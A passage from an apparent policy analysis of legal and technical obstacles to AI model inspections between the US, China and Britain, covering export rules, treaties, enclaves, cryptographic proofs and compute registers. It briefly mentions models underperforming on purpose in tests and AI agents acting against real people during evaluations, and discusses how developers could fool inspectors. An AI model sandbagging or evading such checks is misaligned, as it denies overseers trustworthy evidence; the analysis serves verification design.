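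Congress would also have to change any existing statute that blocked inspections. The 2024 act on sending Americans' data to foreign adversaries has no exemption for inspections, and the Atomic Energy Act would still protect nuclear weapons information. A law that put American government evaluators inside AI companies would not by itself admit foreign ones, who would need a separate provision or an existing exception that covered them.

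Either house of the US Congress can block a bill, and 41 senators usually can too. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed both the Data Security Law (DSL) and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), and could amend them. It very rarely refuses the leadership anything, so the harder task would be persuading the security agencies before a proposal reached the committee.

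### A treaty

A treaty is the most demanding route in the United States because two thirds of the senators voting must approve it. The Senate approved the chemical convention by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions, which President Clinton accepted (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). One required the president to certify that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls. The United States then wrote the exception for inspectors itself. An AI treaty could likewise require countries to admit inspectors but let each country decide which of its export rules to change.

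Senate approval does not always make a treaty enforceable in American courts. Courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning its text and the terms of its approval show that it should take effect without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice against Texas. The United States had promised by treaty to comply with such judgments, but Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the court described the Chemical Weapons Convention as not self-executing either.

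A self-executing treaty overrides earlier statutes that conflict with it. A self-executing AI treaty might therefore let a developer show Chinese inspectors data that the 2024 act now protects. But Congress can override the treaty with a later statute, and the Senate can declare, when approving the treaty, that it is not self-executing. Negotiators would therefore be unwise to count on a treaty overriding the act.

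The question matters less where a regulation already refers to international agreements. The exemptions in the ITAR and the Justice Department's data rule could apply to an AI agreement without a new statute if the agreement provided for the access. The president could also conclude the agreement as an executive agreement, without a two-thirds Senate vote, although executive agreements generally cannot override an act of Congress.

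In China, the Standing Committee ratifies important treaties. Article 38 of the PIPL lets companies follow a treaty's conditions for sending personal information abroad, which could replace the usual security assessment or standard contract. Article 36 of the DSL also has a treaty clause, but a developer apparently still needs the Chinese authorities' approval. Neither clause lifts the controls on technology exports or state secrets.

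An AI treaty should therefore do more than promise access "in accordance with national law", since that phrase would leave every obstacle in place. It could list the approvals that each country's developers need and set a deadline for granting them. It could also treat an approval as granted if the authorities miss the deadline, though China would have to write that into its rules before a developer could safely rely on it.

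### Whether law is the real obstacle

One view is that these laws would not prevent inspections once the leaders of the United States and China wanted them. Ministries wrote most of the rules and can rewrite them. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days, and American audit inspectors gained access to Chinese firms within weeks of a protocol that Chinese regulators had resisted for years. BIS also added the OPCW to the exceptions in GOV once the United States had joined the convention.

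Harack and colleagues support this view indirectly, because the barriers they describe are mainly technical and political. They think countries could verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious work on the technology. Officials could write an export exception in much less time. If the two governments distrusted each other too much to start the technical work, there would be no inspections for the exception to cover.

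The opposing view is that secrecy laws, courts and cautious officials outlast leaders. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which widened inspectors' access, in June 1998. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the president issued the order to implement it in February 2008. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed, even though the United States had volunteered for the inspections and they excluded everything important to its security.

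Even after a country ratifies an agreement, its implementing rules can narrow what its leaders agreed to. Congress allows the IAEA to take environmental samples in the United States only if the president finds that this would help the agency detect secret nuclear activities in countries without nuclear weapons. Setting a good example is not a sufficient reason under the statute. On an ordinary visit, an official on the host team decides whether inspectors' requests are reasonable. These rules may all be defensible, but together they let people who never wanted the inspection decide how much inspectors can learn.

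For testing by allies, the first view is largely right. Britain and the United States already cooperate, hardly any statute prevents it, and the White House's reported change of position in October 2026 affected AISI more than any regulation did. Law is a more serious obstacle to inspections between rivals, because ministries cannot make some of the necessary changes. Political will would still have to come first, but a president who supported inspections might leave office before Congress finished changing the law.

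That is a good reason to start the legal work early. BIS could publish a draft exception for AI inspectors before any treaty exists, and the Justice Department could say whether an inspection counts as a commercial transaction. Neither step would oblige the United States to admit inspectors. The history of the Additional Protocol suggests that governments that wait for a signed agreement could lose years, and several generations of models might go uninspected in that time.

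## Inspecting without moving weights or data abroad

An inspection raises fewer legal problems if the inspector never receives the weights or the training data. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, and in 2025 and 2026 they tried some of them on real models and chips. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together to compare the options, for example in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). But much of the technical work does not address the law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware checks for AI agreements, expressly excludes legal and sovereignty problems.

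For each method, a lawyer would ask whether a foreign person learns any export-controlled information, whether data leave the country and whether a foreign authority receives them. The inspector's report can itself be an export.

### Supervised queries

The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the inspector an account. The inspector asks the model questions or sets it tasks, while the developer logs the traffic and limits its volume. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI went further in 2025, giving British and American government testers deep access to their systems.

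*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a correct answer proves that the model has at least the ability tested. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability, since the inspector may have prompted it poorly or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

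Someone has to supervise the model as well as the inspector. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents with internet access acted against real people. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

When inspectors use a model remotely, only its answers cross the border. BIS's traditional view and China's draft catalogue both leave such use uncontrolled, but the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic controlled it. An answer that contains weapons information may still need its own licence.

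### Working on the developer's machines

For a deeper examination, the inspector travels to the developer. The developer can provide a computer that runs the model but has no internet connection, and can check the inspector's notes before the notes leave the building. The inspector can retrain the model, study its internal calculations, read training records and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective because employees can confirm or contradict almost any kind of claim.

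*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. More demanding checks, such as short-notice visits combined with destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible. Even a thorough visit can't show what the developer does elsewhere or after the inspectors leave.

Inspecting weights and data without moving them abroad is technically simple, but American law treats it almost like handing over a copy, because letting an inspector learn controlled technology by looking at it counts as a "release" of that technology. European and Chinese rules on technology exports generally have no such concept.

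### Sealed computing environments

A sealed environment, or enclave, runs on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use such an enclave to test a model without showing the evaluator the weights or the developer the questions:

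1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and scoring program. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
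4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

In 2024 AISI and Anthropic tried an early version with the non-profit OpenMined. They ran GPT-2, an old and very small model, on five rows of biology data. The 2026 trial used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and unused questions from a private benchmark on hazards such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Staff of AVERI, an American non-profit evaluator, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. Trask and colleagues published no scores from either test because they were testing whether the arrangement worked. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

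An enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signature. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. An evaluator that trusts Google reasonably well may accept these terms, but a Chinese ministry presumably would not.

Another weakness is that a developer could submit one model for testing and use another. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this by publishing a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. Anyone who later uses the model through an enclave can check that it is the one the auditor tested. Their prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced fewer than two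 words or word fragments a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost about 48 times as much for the same amount of text. The researchers expect suitable chips to cut the overhead to about five times.

Frontier models are also too large for the equipment used in these trials. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up about 4 terabytes, which would fill at least 50 chips of the kind Google used.

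Between rival countries, the chip manufacturer's nationality also matters. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake, but a single broken enclave could leak the weights. A Californian developer that used both an American and a Chinese enclave would convince the Chinese government more easily, but its weights would be at much greater risk of leaking.

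If the enclave stays in the developer's country and releases only a score, the inspector learns nothing that export law normally controls. The model's full answers, like those AVERI read, carry the same risk as answers to ordinary queries. An enclave in a third country is harder to justify. China would treat installing the model there as an export. The American exclusion for encrypted files covers sending and storing them, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers weights that the enclave decrypts to run the model.

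An American evaluator who uploaded export-controlled test questions about weapons to an enclave in Hangzhou would be exporting them, because the American exclusion does not apply to files stored in China.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The developer first fixes the architecture and commits to the weights, so it can't change them unnoticed. The auditor then chooses test texts. The developer runs the committed model on them and produces a proof of the result, which the auditor checks without seeing the weights or the training data.

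Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover only the benchmarked operations, and a model with 2 trillion parameters is about 150 times larger than the largest one tested.

The method is computationally practical because it examines only the finished model. It can show that the model has a property the auditor defined, but not how much computing power the developer used to train it. Liang and colleagues think a proof of the whole training process would require too much computation to be practical.

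This approach has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without revealing weights or data. The legal position is favourable if the proof reveals only the agreed fact, but Baker and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of this kind did not hide the model's architecture, which might count as controlled technology.

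### Records, sensors and repeated calculations

Verifying a limit on training requires evidence of what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the data centre keeps a register of every job, inspectors check a sample, and the developer shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. The checks are needed because a dishonest developer could invent entries.

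Inspectors can test an entry by repeating part of the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a device record a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. The developer must later show that its declared jobs match those fingerprints. Under the scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer divides training into blocks and saves the state at each boundary, so a checker can repeat any block inside an enclave.

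Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so checkers usually accept outputs that match approximately. A cheater might hide other work within that tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced models' outputs exactly across several types of Nvidia chip. This result does not cover training.

Sensors can help inspectors decide where to look, but would not prove a violation by themselves. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of models and unrelated work. Some recordings included training hidden in work declared as serving users. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell jobs apart by their power consumption if a state is trying to disguise them, though temporary access to the code would help.

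Larger trials are under way. Amodo is building a system for repeating calculations on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes its results, including failures. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that these tools are not ready for use. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably require data centres to shut down.

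Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the cables between groups of chips, a cruder option that might need no records. A group of 128 chips with a slow connection to the outside could still run a model to answer users' questions, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but no code, so they would learn almost nothing that export law protects.

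Fingerprints and totals reveal very little technology, and repeating the calculations on site keeps the weights and data in the country. Harack and colleagues propose doing such work in a data centre that both sides have verified. If the centre were in a neutral country, sending each job there for checking would again raise the question of whether export rules apply.

### Inspectors from the host country

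The host government can instead appoint its own cleared nationals to examine everything and answer a fixed list of questions. The foreign government receives the answers but not the material behind them.

An American developer can show its weights to American staff of CAISI without an export, but showing them to an American who works for a foreign body may count as one. The inspectors' report could also reveal controlled technology. The statement "The run used 6 × 10^25 operations" probably wouldn't, but an explanation of how the developer made the run so efficient might.

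The main weakness is that each government would be vouching for its own companies. The foreign side can reduce this weakness by choosing which jobs to check and attending the interviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. But AISI is a foreign person under US law and a foreign organisation under Chinese law, so its neutrality would not give it more access. China also has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out, so it would have to decide who its inspectors worked for.

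### The methods under US, Chinese and EU rules

The table assumes a foreign government inspector without enforcement powers, a private civilian model and no treaty. It also assumes that the United States and China both require a licence to transfer the model. For that to be true, BIS would first have to issue a new letter and China would have to adopt the draft catalogue.

| Method | United States | China | European Union |
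|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a full copy abroad, for comparison | Licence needed | Licence needed; forbidden if the developer trained it on core data | Clear, unless someone could extract personal data |
| Supervised queries | Undecided, since the June 2026 letter departed from BIS's earlier view | Clear | Clear |
| Examining weights or code on site | Licence needed | Undecided | Clear |
| Reading users' data on site | Clear for most inspectors; undecided for Chinese officials | Undecided | Undecided |
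| Enclave in the host country, score only | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Enclave in a third country, score only | Undecided | Licence needed | Clear, unless someone could extract personal data |
| Cryptographic proof | Clear if it hides the architecture | Clear | Clear |
| Job records and repeated calculations on site | Clear if the records omit training methods | Undecided, since the records may be important data | Clear |
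| Host-country inspectors, conclusions only | Clear | Clear | Clear |

"Clear" means that the published rules appear to allow the method, not that an authority has confirmed it. China also requires approval before a developer provides any data stored in China to an inspector who enforces the law, such as the EU's AI Office. No method lets a foreigner see American nuclear weapons data without an agreement between governments.

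### A training-compute limit in California and Hangzhou

Suppose the United States, Britain and China agree that nobody will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A joint team will check one laboratory in California and one in Hangzhou, but none of the three countries has changed its laws. The American member works for CAISI, the British member for AISI and the Chinese member for a ministry. Each laboratory has 50,000 chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second.

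At full speed, a training run at the limit would take 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. The 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, so each laboratory has to account for roughly 94% of its chip time to rule out a hidden run of that size. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of full speed, accounting for 84% would be enough. A careful inspector would still require 94%, because a cheater might train more efficiently.

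In California, all three members first count the chips and trace the cables. The laboratory covers screens and papers, as hosts do in nuclear inspections. Looking at racks of machines reveals little technology, so this step should not need a licence.

All three then read the register, which gives the length, number of chips and total operations of each job but not the training methods. One entry describes a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each word fragment and learned from 50 trillion fragments. At six operations per parameter per fragment, the run took 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, it would have occupied all of them for about 35 days. If the electricity records show 70 days, the laboratory would have to explain the difference.

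Once the register is final, the British and Chinese members choose jobs at random to be repeated. The American may read the code and watch the calculations. The British member can probably join her, because the control list currently has no entry for weights, but a new letter could end that immediately. The laboratory should ask BIS before showing code to the Chinese member, since a licence requirement can depend on the recipient and the intended use. His colleagues also may not describe controlled code to him in detail, because that could be a release too. For each job, he learns the number of operations and whether the repeated calculation matched.

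Only the machine that repeats the job needs the training data, so nobody on the team has to read it. American restrictions on personal data therefore hardly matter here.

The inspection stops at any job that involves secret military or nuclear work. If such jobs take up more than about 6% of the chip time, the team can't confirm that the laboratory kept to the limit.

In Hangzhou, the laboratory should get approvals before the team arrives, because two foreign officials will read the register, which is data stored in China. Neither CAISI nor AISI can punish the laboratory, but without official guidance it would be wise to ask for approval under the Data Security Law anyway. China has not named the body that grants this approval, and Asia Society lists eight state bodies with a stake in the subject, including the security services and the army. The laboratory must also find out whether the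 register counts as important data. If it does, the security assessment can take 45 working days.

The team may want to bring its own machine to repeat calculations. If the machine contains advanced American chips, taking it to China requires American permission. CAISI might be able to use the exception for US agencies' official equipment, but AISI probably could not.

With the approvals in place, all three members can count the chips and read the register. The Chinese member reads the code, while the American and British members choose which jobs to repeat and see only whether the results match. They can ask engineers how long a run lasted. If the engineers explained their training methods in detail, the laboratory might need a technology export licence once the revised catalogue takes effect. Repeating the jobs may be harder if the laboratory uses Chinese chips, since Cankaya obtained exact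 matches only on Nvidia hardware. Neither foreign member may see state secrets or core data.

The joint report gives the total operations, the number of jobs checked and the share of chip time explained. It should be able to leave both countries, though the Chinese approval should mention it expressly. A mismatch would be harder to handle, because the best evidence of a violation would be the code and saved weights that the foreign members may not see. The three governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond, for example by running a second calculation in an enclave that experts from all three countries have examined.

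### Whether such inspections are too shallow

Critics can object that an inspector who never holds the weights is easy to fool. Because the developer controls the building and the machines, it could show the inspector a harmless model while running a more dangerous one elsewhere. On this view, the inspection methods that cause the fewest legal problems do so because they reveal too little to the inspector.

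The objection is mostly mistaken when applied to a limit on training compute. An inspector with a full copy of the weights could count the parameters but could not reliably work out how much data the developer used, and so could not tell how many operations the training took. The copy would not reveal a secret data centre either. Governments would have to find one by other means, such as tracking chips from the factory.

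Random checks can also detect cheating without examining everything. Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory disguises a forbidden run as ordinary jobs, so that 6% of its recorded chip time is false. If inspectors rerun the work from 50 equal slices of the recorded time, chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false slice is 0.94^50, or about 5%. This assumes that a false slice always fails the check, which current tools cannot guarantee against a determined state.

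The objection is much stronger for limits on what a model can do. An inspector who can only send queries may miss an ability the developer has hidden, and Trask and colleagues accept that some tests need direct access to the weights. The inspector could get that access without taking a copy, by working on site or through an enclave. But on-site work may need an American licence, and the enclaves tried so far could not hold a frontier model or withstand a hostile government. For now, rivals that wanted to limit dangerous abilities would have to license deeper access or accept test results they could not fully trust.
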